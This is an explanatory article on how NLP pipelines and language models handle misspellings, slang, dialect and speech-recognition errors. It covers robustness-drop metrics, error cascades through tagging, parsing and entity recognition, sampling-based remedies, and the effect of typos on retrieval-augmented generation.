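# How language models and older NLP pipelines handle misspellings, slang and ungrammatical text

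## What counts as noisy text, and how tolerance of it is measured

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation programs, search engines, spam filters and chatbots. Developers have typically trained and tested this software on edited writing, but its users mistype words, skip apostrophes, write "sooo", follow the grammar of their own region or community, and use abbreviations that only their colleagues understand. NLP researchers call text noisy if it departs from edited standard writing, whether or not the writer made a mistake.

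Estimates of how much text is noisy depend on how noise is identified. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a 2013 measurement in which roughly a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from the reference vocabulary, but so were 17% of the words in edited English, presumably mostly names and technical terms. A word's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Human judgement varies too. *A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*, by van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord, reports that annotators rewriting five collections of English text into standard form changed between 3.3% and 28.7% of the words. The low figure comes from a fairly tidy customer-support forum, and the high one from a project whose rules also covered capital letters and let annotators add or delete words.

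### Slips, habits and conventions

A typing error, or typo, is an unintended change of characters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its four basic forms: replacement ("ideaa" for "ideas"), insertion ("greenm" for "green"), deletion ("Coorless" for "Colorless") and swapping two letters ("furioulsy" for "furiously"). Other misspellings come from not knowing how to spell the word. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* gives "recieve" and "memerys" as examples. To tell the two kinds apart, van der Goot and colleagues had annotators ask whether the sender would make the same mistake if they sent the message again.

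People writing in a second language may also make errors because they don't know a grammatical rule or because they carry one over from their first language. These errors often follow regular patterns. In their survey *Misspellings in natural language processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2026) mention "de" for "the" as typical of native Spanish speakers, and describe programs that use misspellings as clues to a writer's first language.

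Writers also use spelling variants on purpose or by convention, such as "pls", "soooo" and "2moro". Slang is informal vocabulary that marks a group or a setting, and it overlaps with neologisms, which are words or senses that entered use recently. Specialist shorthand looks similar but belongs to a workplace. In the workplace reports behind *Word-level Lexical Normalisation using Context-Dependent Embeddings* (2019), abbreviations were the largest category of non-standard word, mainly because "ee" was so often used for "employee". The reports also used "x-c" for "cross-cut", which no general dictionary would help a reader interpret.

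Some noise comes from machines. Speech recognition, which turns sound into text, can leave in every "um", confuse words that sound alike, or put word boundaries in the wrong place. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer dictation tools also rewrite what the speaker said, so the text can be fluent and still differ from the request. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters, makes different mistakes from people. According to *An Unsupervised Normalization Algorithm for Noisy Text* (2021), people usually get the first few letters of a word right, whereas OCR can corrupt any position, and the correct form may not appear anywhere in the collection.

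### Why "error" is the wrong word for dialect

Van der Goot and colleagues sorted 1,204 pairs of non-standard words and their replacements into 14 categories. A second annotator labelled 150 of the pairs and mostly agreed with the first. But annotators can agree on a label that a linguist would reject. In this scheme, "favourite" counts as a spelling error because the target was American English, and "fina", replaced by "going to", counts as slang.

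"Finna", the more usual spelling, is part of the grammar of some varieties of English. eWAVE's *New quasi-modals*, an entry in an online atlas of these varieties, lists it among expressions that work much like auxiliary verbs and glosses "I'm finna go" as "I'm about to go". Language Log's *Finna*, a post on a linguistics blog, first derives it from "fixing to", but the author considers "fitting to" a more probable source in an update. The post adds that "fixing to" is more immediate than "going to": a person can be "going to" travel the world some day, but would hardly be "fixing to". Replacing "finna" with "going to" therefore loses a little of the meaning.

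A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), described African American English as systematic and rule-governed, and called the labels "slang" and "ungrammatical" incorrect and demeaning. The slang label may come partly from the research of the 1960s and 1970s, which concentrated on adolescent boys and young men in inner cities, although speakers of all ages use the variety, as APiCS Online's *African American English* explains. Writing "finna" is not an error, because it follows a rule of the dialect. When a test pairs a dialect sentence with a standard one, the standard version is therefore a comparison, not a correction.

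### Intended and unintended variation

Whether a misspelling is intentional matters because deliberate variation carries information. "Sooo good" is stronger than "so good", and correcting the spelling removes the emphasis. Intended variants also tend to recur in the same forms and settings, so a system can learn them, while accidental errors can occur anywhere. Sperduti and Moreo report a 2020 study of Reddit and Twitter along these lines. Some people also misspell words on purpose to evade content filters, which makes moderation harder than reading ordinary informal writing.

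Still, whether a writer intended a misspelling is an imperfect guide to how hard it is to correct. Van der Goot and colleagues ran MoNoise, a program that rewrites tweets into standard spelling, on their labelled data. It corrected nearly all the missing apostrophes, which are unintended, and nearly all deliberate endings like "droppin". It did badly on typing errors and on deliberate respellings by sound, such as "rizky" for "risky". For this program, at least, the regularity of a misspelling seems to have mattered more than whether the writer intended it.

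### An example sentence

The made-up sentence "apple finna drop teh new fone 2moro" combines several of these kinds of noise. In edited standard English it would read "Apple is about to release the new phone tomorrow."

| As written | Standard form | What is non-standard |
|---|---|---|
| apple | Apple | No capital, so the company's name looks like the fruit |
| (no word) | is | Dialect grammar: African American English can omit "is" here |
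| finna | about to | Dialect grammar |
| drop | release | Slang sense of an ordinary verb |
| teh | the | Typing error, two letters swapped |
| new | new | Nothing |
| fone | phone | Spelling variant, by sound |
| 2moro | tomorrow | Spelling variant: a numeral for its sound, with letters left out |

Some of these labels depend on a guess about the writer. Someone who writes "fone" might not know the standard spelling, and someone who writes "finna" might be borrowing it as internet slang.

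### Two kinds of system

A staged pipeline is a series of separate programs, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. Tokenising splits the text into words and punctuation marks. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on; "drop" can be either, and here it is a verb. Parsing works out the grammatical structure, such as that "apple" is the subject of "drop" and "fone" its object. Named-entity recognition finds names and sorts them into types such as person, place or organisation, so it should mark "apple" as an organisation. The final task the user wants done then draws on these labels, whether that is translating the sentence, answering a question about it, or recording that a company plans to release a product. Developers sometimes add a normalisation stage at the start, which rewrites noisy input into standard spelling or grammar. *Multimodular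 Text Normalization of Dutch User-Generated Content* tested this by running a tagger, an entity recogniser and a lemmatiser (a program that reduces words to their dictionary form) before and after normalisation.

A pretrained language model is a single neural network trained to predict words in a very large body of text. A large language model (LLM) is a big pretrained model, usually trained further to follow instructions. It takes in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and can produce an answer without first labeling parts of speech or parsing the sentence. Its training text normally includes unedited web pages, so "teh" and "2moro" probably appear in it many times. Sperduti and Moreo suspect that this exposure helps explain why commercial LLMs resist misspellings better than older systems, though the companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure. A pretrained model can also serve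 as one stage of a pipeline, so the two categories overlap.

### Where the noise in a test comes from

Researchers usually measure tolerance by giving a system the same items twice, once clean and once noisy. Natural noise consists of errors people really made. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2021 experiment in which volunteers retyped questions without being able to correct their mistakes, which produced natural errors and a clean original for each. This is slow, and researchers more often use synthetic noise, which a program inserts. Hybrid noise consists of real misspellings inserted into text where they did not originally occur. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) uses this kind of noise, with typos gathered from Wikipedia's edit histories, including 9,370 in English and 3,300 in Hindi.

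Some generators of synthetic noise imitate human typos more closely than others. MulTypo, built by Zhao and colleagues, replaces a letter only with a neighbouring one on the keyboard for that language, and swaps two adjacent letters in a word only if different hands type them. It puts typos in long words more often than short ones and leaves numbers unchanged. On average, people judged 10 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 for a simple generator that ignored the keyboard.

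The source of the typos changes the results a great deal. Zhao and colleagues gave one mid-sized model maths word problems in four languages, at a typo rate of 40%. It scored 26.0 with the simple generator's typos, 36.2 with typos from Wikipedia and 42.7 with MulTypo's. Part of the gap between the last two scores may arise because the Wikipedia collection also replaces some words with others that have a different meaning. Even so, a 40% typo rate clearly doesn't mean the same thing from one paper to the next. A high rate may also be unrealistic. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* treats an intensity of about 0.3, on a scale where 1.0 alters everything that can be altered, as closest to what users write.

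Worst-case noise, also called adversarial noise, is synthetic noise that a search procedure has selected for the damage it does. Random typos help estimate the effect on an ordinary user, while worst-case typos show what could happen to an unlucky user or what a hostile one could cause. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests both kinds. Its random test put keyboard slips into 5%, 10% or 20% of the words in a set of short commands. Its worst-case test attacked one model, Laya, on 200 items per language, and a few typos were enough to flip confident decisions. It tested the other system, Jev, only with random noise, so the worst-case results don't show which system is more robust.

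### The robustness drop

The usual measure of tolerance is the robustness drop, the score on clean input minus the score on the noisy version of the same items. The score may be accuracy, or F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. There are two ways to state the drop:

absolute drop = clean score − noisy score

relative drop = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ clean score

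They can rank the same systems differently. Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma model at a typo rate of 10%, averaging over tasks and languages. They give the noisy scores and the relative drops, from which the other two columns follow, approximately:

| Gemma model | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.82 | 21.46 | 2.36 | 9.9% |
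| Medium | 51.43 | 48.50 | 2.93 | 5.7% |
| Large | 61.38 | 59.11 | 2.27 | 3.7% |

The medium model loses the most points of the three, but the small one loses by far the largest share of its score. The drop in points is how many more answers in a hundred go wrong, which is what a user notices, while the relative drop is how much of its ability a system has lost. Comparing one paper's points with another's percentages can therefore mislead. Hu and colleagues report the average drop from six kinds of spoken-style input as both 6.2 points and a relative loss of 9.7%, and the second figure looks about one and a half times as large even though both describe the same drop.

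Neither version works well for systems that score near the bottom of the scale. A system that guesses among four options gets 25% right however many errors the question contains, so its score doesn't drop and it looks perfectly robust. Even among models that do better than guessing, a high score on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants done. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best overall clean score, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost least to typos. The typo result rests on a single random draw of typos.

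*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) keeps only the items a model answers correctly when they are clean. The clean score is then 100% by construction, so the absolute and relative drops are equal and there is no need to choose between them. However, noise can then only lower the score, since there are no wrong answers left that it could turn into right ones by luck. A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. When Hu and colleagues ran identical clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. In a full test set, flips in the two directions can largely cancel out, but in a set of previously correct answers, every flip would count as damage from typos, including those that would have happened without any.

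A drop in performance on altered text counts against the model only if a person could still recover the original task from that text.

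## Why errors build up in systems made of stages

In a staged pipeline, a mistake about one word can lead to a wrong final answer even if every later stage works as intended. The example below shows an invented run on the sentence "apple finna drop teh new fone 2moro". It leaves out the separate problems that "teh", "fone" and "2moro" would cause.

The tokeniser correctly splits the sentence at the spaces. The part-of-speech tagger then has to label "drop" as a noun or a verb. In "Apple will drop the new phone", the word "will" would show that "drop" is a verb, because a verb usually follows "will". But the tagger's training text didn't contain "finna", so the tagger lacks that clue and labels "drop" as a noun. The parser relies on this label, so it finds no verb and groups "apple finna drop" into a noun phrase built like "lemon cough drop".

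The entity recogniser uses this parse as evidence. With the right parse, it would probably have marked "apple" as an organisation. But in this parse the lower-case "apple" describes a kind of drop, which makes it look more like a flavour, so the recogniser marks nothing. As a result, the last program, which records companies' product releases, finds no company and no release.

This is an error cascade, which NLP researchers also call error propagation. The parser and the entity recogniser produced reasonable output for the input they received. The tagger may even have come close to the right answer. Suppose it gave "noun" a probability of 55% and "verb" 45%. Most pipelines pass on only the most probable answer, called the 1-best output, so the parser receives "noun" with no indication that "verb" was almost as likely.

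### The arithmetic of stages

Suppose a system has five stages, each handles 95% of items correctly, and their errors are independent. Then 77% of items (0.95^5) pass through all five stages without an error. At 80% accuracy per stage, only 33% do. These calculations require accuracy per item, but developers usually report a tagger's accuracy per word. By the same rule, a tagger that labels 95% of words correctly gets every word right in only 70% of seven-word sentences.

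These sums explain how small error rates add up, but they leave out the cascade itself. If errors really were independent, the parser would do just as well with wrong tags as with right ones, and the wrong label on "drop" would have misled nobody. For a stage A that feeds a stage B, a better formula keeps the two cases apart:

P(B right) = P(A right) × P(B right | A right) + P(A wrong) × P(B right | A wrong)

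The upright bar means "given that". With invented numbers:

| | Edited text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B right when A is right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B right when A is wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B right overall | 0.895 | 0.785 |

B loses 11 points although B itself has not changed. Every point that A loses lowers B's score by 0.55 of a point, the difference between 0.95 and 0.40. With real noisy text the loss would probably be larger, because B often processes the same misspelt words as A and would do worse even with perfect input from A.

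Errors are also not independent because some items are hard for every stage. A long sentence or an unfamiliar word can cause separate mistakes in the tagger, the parser and the entity recogniser, so mistakes cluster on the same items. Five stages that each score 95% in the running system could therefore leave more than 77% of items fully correct, and as many as 95% if they all failed on exactly the same ones. The 77% figure is a useful warning that errors can build up, but it doesn't reliably predict how many items will be fully correct. The user also doesn't always need every stage to be right. In the invented example, B still gives the right answer in 40% of the cases where A fails.

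Lê and Fokkens (2017), in *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often one mistake leads to another within a single stage. Their parser builds the structure of a sentence through a series of decisions that it cannot revise. In "waves hit stocks themselves on the Big Board", it finished with "stocks" too early, so it could not put "themselves" in its proper place, and it later wrongly attached "on" to "themselves". To find out whether the first mistake led to the second, Lê and Fokkens corrected one wrong decision at a time and reran the parser until the whole parse was right. If this took fewer corrections than there had been wrong decisions, they counted the difference as propagated errors.

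Of the parser's 5,177 wrong decisions, 1,399 (27%) were propagated from earlier ones, so most of its mistakes had other causes, at least on the edited text of the test. Lê and Fokkens also retrained the parser on sequences of decisions that included its own mistakes. The retrained version with the fewest wrong decisions made 4,345, and a drop in propagated errors accounted for about half of the improvement. In the formula's terms, training can raise P(B right | A wrong) as well as P(A right).

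### Passing on more than one answer

One way to measure how an early stage's errors affect later stages is to replace its output with a perfect version and leave everything else alone. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) cites such a comparison for semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom. In a sentence about a car maker that sold 1,214 cars in the U.S. last year, the maker is the agent, the cars are the patient, and the year and the country are modifiers. A role labeller from 2005 had an F1 of 91.2 with parses made by hand and 80.0 with a parser's output. The parser's mistakes account for the 11.2-point difference. If the parse contains no phrase for a role, the labeller has almost no chance of finding that role.

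Finkel and colleagues blamed much of this kind of loss on 1-best passing, and proposed to treat the whole pipeline as a Bayesian network. This is a way of describing several uncertain quantities by stating how the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Each stage becomes one quantity, and its possible values are all the outputs it could give, such as every possible parse of the sentence. If a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the n stages, and the "parents" of a stage are the earlier outputs that it uses directly, the probability of one complete set of outputs is:

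P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = P(a₁ | parents of a₁) × P(a₂ | parents of a₂) × … × P(aₙ | parents of aₙ)

For the pipeline in the example, with every probability also depending on the words of the sentence, this becomes:

P(tags, parse, entities) = P(tags) × P(parse | tags) × P(entities | tags, parse)

A 1-best pipeline chooses the most probable tags, then the most probable parse for those tags, and then the most probable entities for that parse. But the user wants only the entities. The probability of a set of entities is the sum of P(tags, parse, entities) over all possible tags and parses, and the set with the highest sum may not be the one the pipeline chooses.

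Computing this sum in full is usually impractical because the number of possible parses grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Finkel and colleagues approximated it by sampling. The first stage draws an output at random, favoring more probable ones, and each later stage draws an output given what the stage before it drew. The system repeats this process many times and chooses the most frequent final answer.

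These numbers, again invented, show the effect. The tagger gives "drop" a 45% chance of being a verb and a 55% chance of being a noun. The final stage answers yes, a company is planning a release, 90% of the time when the tag is "verb" and 30% of the time when it is "noun". The 1-best pipeline always uses "noun", the more likely tag, and so answers no. Under sampling, about 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30, or 57%, of runs end in yes, so the majority vote is yes.

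The method was appealing partly because it required little new code. A program that computes probabilities to find the best answer can usually draw random answers from them too. If the final question has only two possible answers, a few runs are enough, no matter how many parses are possible along the way.

Finkel and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was semantic role labelling, where a parser fed a role labeller and they drew 50 samples per sentence. The second was textual entailment, which means deciding whether one passage supports another. For example, a report that coffee may reduce the risk of diseases supports the statement that coffee drinking has health benefits. For this task, an entity recogniser fed a parser, which fed the program that made the decision, and they drew 25 samples. Core roles in the table exclude modifiers such as time and place.

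| Test | 1-best | 50-best list | Sampling | Gain from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, core roles (F1) | 78.50 | 79.24 | 79.18 | 0.68 |
| Penn Treebank, all roles (F1) | 76.58 | 77.16 | 77.31 | 0.73 |
| Brown corpus, core roles (F1) | 68.00 | 69.13 | 69.16 | 1.16 |
| Brown corpus, all roles (F1) | 63.38 | 64.69 | 64.64 | 1.26 |
| Textual entailment (accuracy, %) | 59.13 | not reported | 60.88 | 1.75 |

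(The paper's running text seems to swap the two Brown gains.) A gain of more than one point was large by the standards of the time, since the four best systems in a 2005 competition had finished within one point of each other on the Brown data. But 0.7 points is very little compared with the 11.2 points lost to automatic parsing. The comparison is rough, because Finkel and colleagues used a different parser, but it suggests that throwing away the alternatives was only a small part of the problem.

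### Why the gains were small

Some of the shortfall came from components that could not be converted. The role labeller still worked from a list of its best candidates, so any labelling missing from the list had a probability of zero. In the entailment system, one step matched the two passages using scores that were not probabilities, and there was no clear way to sample from those scores.

Influence also ran only from earlier stages to later ones. A parse that leads to implausible semantic roles should become less probable, but in this design the role labeller's output cannot change the parser's probabilities. Finkel and colleagues suggested a network with influence in both directions as the next step, and expected it to help more.

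Even a better-engineered sampler can recover a reading only if the early stage gave it a fair probability. Sampling worked for "drop" because the tagger gave "verb" a fair probability. If that probability had been 2%, about 98 runs in 100 would have carried the same mistake, and the vote would have confirmed it. A stage may well give a high probability to a wrong reading when the input contains dialect grammar or slang absent from its training text.

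The parser had learned from the Penn Treebank, so its first choice was right more often there, and sampling helped more on the less familiar Brown sentences. Keeping alternatives seems to help most when the text differs from the training text, provided the right reading is still among them.

The simpler alternative is a k-best list, in which a stage passes on its k most probable answers instead of one. Finkel and colleagues gave several reasons to prefer sampling. The parser could reach the same parse by more than one route, so its 50 best routes contained only about half as many different parses. On the Brown sentences, the system considered about 25% more possible role labellings with 50 samples than with a 50-best list. If a stage depends on two earlier ones, a 50-best list from each gives 2,500 combinations to try. In a long pipeline that cuts its list back to k at every stage, few of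 the first stage's alternatives may remain at the end.

None of this visibly affected the scores, which were about equal for the two methods. The role-labelling pipeline had only two stages, so the comparison didn't test the argument about long pipelines.

In a more recent speech-translation system, described in *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025), translating the speech recogniser's first candidate gave a BLEU score of 32.9, and translating the best candidate in its k-best list gave 36.0. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with one made by a person. Identifying the best candidate takes a correct answer to compare it with, which a working system doesn't have, so the 3.1-point difference is closer to a ceiling than to an expected gain. According to the paper, a recogniser chooses badly between candidates that sound alike because it learns less about which sentences are plausible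 than the translation model in the later stage does.

### Deciding two things at once

A joint model makes the decisions of different stages together, so that each can affect the others. Hebrew is one of the clearest cases for building one. Tsarfaty, Seker and colleagues (2019) explain in *What's Wrong with Hebrew NLP?* that a single written word can stand for "and when from the lab", so a program has to cut it into parts before it can parse the sentence. But Hebrew writing leaves out most vowels, and the same letters can often be cut in several ways. One string can mean "orbit", "the coffee" or "her perimeter", and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Cutting and parsing therefore depend on each other, and a program that does one before the other has to guess at the first.

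Tsarfaty and colleagues' system starts from a lattice, a network in which each path is one way of dividing up the whole sentence. It chooses a path and a parse together. At each step it keeps several of the most promising combinations, so it can still choose a division that looked unlikely at first if the grammar supports it. They report that this system outperformed both their own pipeline and the other available Hebrew systems.

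A joint model can still choose the right reading only if the lattice contains it. This model takes its readings from a dictionary of more than 500,000 entries. For words not in the dictionary, it uses the ten most likely analyses of rare words in its training data. It is therefore known to have trouble with specialist vocabulary, and presumably would with misspelt words too.

In *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling*, Adel and Schütze (2019) traced mistakes in a long pipeline back to individual stages, which makes the paper useful for judging how much joint modelling gains. Slot filling means answering questions such as "Who founded Apple?" from a large collection of documents. Their system expanded the name with aliases, retrieved documents, checked that each document was about the right Apple, extracted candidate answers, and used a classifier to accept or reject each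 candidate.

They examined 120 wrong answers by hand. The final classifier caused 61% of them, candidate extraction 21%, the alias stage 9% and the check on names 2%. The rest had no single clear cause. Most extraction mistakes were entity recognition errors, such as labelling the person in "people like Bloomberg" as an organisation.

These figures understate the cascade's effect, because the 120 cases were answers the system shouldn't have given and don't include right answers it never found. The early stages in this system did most of their damage by losing right answers. After document retrieval, 78.82% of the right answers were still within reach, but only 59.64% were when the classifier began. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have had an F1 of no more than 74.72.

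Adel and Schütze also compared ways of giving the classifier information about entity types, which should help it tell "Apple launches iPhone" from "SpaceX launches Falcon 9". Without types, the system had an F1 of 21.76. When a separate program chose the types first and passed them on, F1 fell to 18.92. Training the two tasks together brought it to 22.17, and a second joint method reached 22.08. The joint models gained less than half a point over using no types. Their main advantage was avoiding the harm from wrong types being passed on as fact.

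### When the last stage is a language model

A large language model can replace the tagger, parser and entity recogniser, which removes the stages where "drop" was mishandled. But developers often put another program in front of the model, and the model then depends on that program's output as the parser depended on the tagger's.

In many voice assistants, for example, the language model receives only a speech recogniser's transcript. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (2026), Jung and Choi turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech and added background noise at seven levels. They then gave the transcripts to four language models, together with a passage that contained the answer.

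With light noise, the models kept about 99% of the F1 they reached on the original written questions. At the noisiest level, which had roughly one character error for every two characters, they kept 63% to 71%. Stronger language models did not keep a larger share, and the model with the lowest score on the original questions kept the most. Jung and Choi conclude that the main bottleneck is information lost in the transcript.

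A very small recognition mistake can change the meaning of a question. In one case, the recogniser turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". The new question also makes sense, so nothing in its wording signals an error, though the accompanying passage might. Jung and Choi added a sentence warning the model that the question came from speech recognition and might contain mistakes. This made almost no difference to the two largest models and lowered the F1 of one smaller model from 0.606 to 0.569.

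If the transcript is the bottleneck, a model that takes in sound directly should do better, and in this study one did. Its F1 was 0.850 without added noise and 0.630 in the worst noise, compared with 0.813 and 0.518 for one of the study's pipelines, which was built on the same language model.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the opposite under noise. Billa compared four speech models with pipelines in English, using the same language model in both where possible. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, the strongest pipeline lost between 0.5% and 4.2% in accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words. The speech models lost between 3.9% and 12.7% on two of those tasks. The pipelines' recogniser was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, which probably reduced the errors that reached the language model.

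Billa also examined the internal activity of two of the speech models and found that both relied largely on an internal form of the text. Removing the text information from that activity reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing an equal amount at random did much less damage. One of the models, Ultravox, behaved very much like its matching pipeline. When both were wrong in a news-sorting task, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On another question, both recognized "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. A single model can thus contain something like a transcription stage and make the same kind of mistake as a pipeline. However, 81% of the shared errors on the news task were not cascades, because the words had come through correctly and the language model had still chosen the wrong category.

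Both studies used the same recogniser and mostly synthetic voices, so neither factor explains why their results disagree. They differ in language, type of noise, task and choice of speech model, and Jung and Choi tested only one speech model. For now, the safest reading is that removing the transcript helps only if the speech model handles noise at least as well as the recogniser does.

The two designs can also fail in different ways. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model then got both the object and the action wrong. The speech model often recovered the general intention when the transcript was badly wrong, but in another case it replaced "rap" with "rock", whereas a pipeline with a correct transcript has the exact word as input.

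### Typos in front of a search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection for documents related to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. A typo in the question can cause errors both in the search and when the model reads the question.

In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) put errors into some of the questions in six collections. A standard system's average F1 was 41.84 with no corrupted questions, 38.04 when 20% of them contained errors and 34.39 when 40% did. These averages understate the effect on the corrupted questions because most questions were still clean. If the clean questions scored as before, the corrupted ones lost about 19 points on average, or nearly half their score. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the errors left the meaning intact, so they still counted the original answers as correct. Some of the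 loss may therefore come from questions that a person couldn't have read either.

Errors in a question can cause a system to retrieve worse documents, and they can also make the question harder for the model to answer. Researchers tested these two effects separately. The model's answers improved when it was given the documents that the clean question would have retrieved, even though the question it read still contained errors. Its answers also improved when it was given the clean question with the badly chosen documents. They improved most when both were corrected.

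Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, separated the stages in a similar way, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Typos did great damage when the models had to answer from memory. When the models had the right documents, they mostly recovered, particularly when only 10% of the words contained typos. Changes in the complete system's score followed changes in retrieval more closely than changes in the language model's performance. For one pairing of retriever and model, on general-knowledge questions with typos in 25% of the words, the change in the final score had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in retrieval and 0.03 with the change in the model's performance when it had the right documents. Even 0.40 is modest, so the change in retrieval doesn't explain most of the change in the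 final score.

Perçin and colleagues found that older retrievers that match exact words handled typos better than dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns the question and each document into a long list of numbers, then looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. Typos may do less harm in exact matching because the correctly spelt words still match, while in a dense retriever one misspelt word can shift the numbers for the whole question.

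Newer dense retrievers have narrowed this weakness. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelt one keyword per question, as in "ontario pc paryt", and measured the relative loss in the quality of the top ten results. These are approximate figures for MS MARCO, a collection of short web searches:

| Retriever | Type | Loss from one misspelt keyword |
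|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Older, smaller language model | 42% |
| BGE-M3 | Older, smaller language model | 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | General-purpose, built on an LLM | 6–12% |
| DIVER, ReasonEmbed | Built on an LLM and specialised for reasoning | 27% |

The questions in this collection average six words, so one misspelt keyword removes much of the evidence. On a collection with longer questions, Contriever lost about 24%, and the other retrievers differed less from one another. Li and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models may benefit from noisy web text in their training, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The two reasoning models did poorly, so building a retriever on a large language model isn't enough by itself to make it robust to misspellings. Zhang and colleagues and Perçin and colleagues both used older retrievers, so a system with one of the better new ones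 would probably lose less than theirs did.

Some systems let the language model decide whether to search, which adds an early decision that can go wrong. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested such systems on questions that require several facts. With spelling errors, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, fell from 63.4% to 50.6%. In some cases the system skipped a search it needed, so the later steps had no documents to correct the mistake. The errors were heavy, though. One twelve-word question had five words altered and began "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Ordinary rewording also had an effect. Across two human rewrites of each question, one model's decision about whether to search changed in up to 55% of cases.

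## Why tools trained on edited text failed on tweets and dialect

The early stages of a pipeline made many mistakes on tweets, and any of them could start an error cascade. Around 2011, researchers began to test the standard English tools on Twitter. Most of these tools had been trained on newspaper text, much of it from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ritter, Clark and colleagues (2011) reported in *Named Entity Recognition in Tweets* that a leading part-of-speech tagger labelled about 97% of words correctly in news but only 80% in tweets. Language models have since replaced most tools of this kind, but the figures below still show which features of edited text the tools depended on.

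### The clues a tagger used

A statistical tagger or entity recogniser turned each word into a set of clues, called features. The recogniser in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Word Representations for Twitter Named Entity Recognition* (Cherry and Guo, 2015) used the word itself, the word in lower case, its first and last few letters, and its "shape", which turns "Apple Inc." into "Aa Aa.". It also used the two words on either side. Many other systems added lists of known names, called gazetteers, and the labels from earlier stages of the pipeline.

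In training, the program learned a weight for each combination of a clue and a label. It then preferred the label with the highest total:

score(label) = sum of the weights that the word's clues have for that label

A word that never occurred in the training text has no weight of its own, so the other clues have to decide. In edited text they often can, since "-ing" suggests a verb and a capital letter in mid-sentence suggests a name. In "apple finna drop teh new fone 2moro", most of them are missing:

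| Word | What the tagger lost | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
| apple | The capital letter | A known word that usually means the fruit, and name lists that may offer both a company and a food |
| finna | The word itself, and any familiar verb ending | Its position after a noun |
| drop | Helpful neighbours, such as "will" before it and "the" after it | A known word that can be a noun or a verb |
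| teh | The word itself, which would have announced a noun | Its neighbours |
| new | Its neighbours on both sides | A known adjective |
| fone | The word itself | "new" before it, which suggests a noun |
| 2moro | The word itself | An initial digit, which suggests a number or a product code |

When a tagger uses the two words on each side of a word as clues, one misspelling can affect the labels of five words. The tagger would still guess some labels correctly, and would probably tag "fone" as a noun. But taggers learned how to label unknown words from news, where those words are very often names. Ritter and colleagues found that only about a third of the unknown words in tweets were proper nouns.

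### Why a few more unknown words did so much damage

In *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (2013), Baldwin, Cook and colleagues found that about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, the figure cited at the start. They compared English text from several sources after removing web links and most hashtags and user names. They also ran 4,000 sentences from each source through a hand-built English grammar that, unlike most parsers, is designed to reject ungrammatical sentences.

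| Source | Words not in the dictionary | Sentences the grammar could not parse |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (two samples) | 24–25% | 37–38% |
| YouTube comments | 20% | 32% |
| Web forums | 18% | 36% |
| Blogs | 21% | 35% |
| Wikipedia | 19% | 26% |
| British National Corpus (edited) | 17% | 23% |

The differences are smaller than Twitter's reputation suggests, and many of the sentences that could not be parsed were good English. Baldwin and colleagues examined parsing failures by hand and attributed 32% of those in one Twitter sample to ungrammatical writing, 24% to errors by the programs that prepared the text, and 18% to gaps in the parser's grammar. By that count, only about 12% of all sentences in the sample were ungrammatical.

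The tagger lost 17 points when the share of words missing from a dictionary rose by only about 8, partly because a tagger's vocabulary comes from its training text, which contains far fewer words than a dictionary. In *#hardtoparse*, Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011) found that 2.8% of the words in a news test were missing from the *Wall Street Journal* training text, compared with 16.6% in tweets (14.0% without the placeholders that stood in for user names and links). More than half of the words that their tagger got wrong were missing from its training text.

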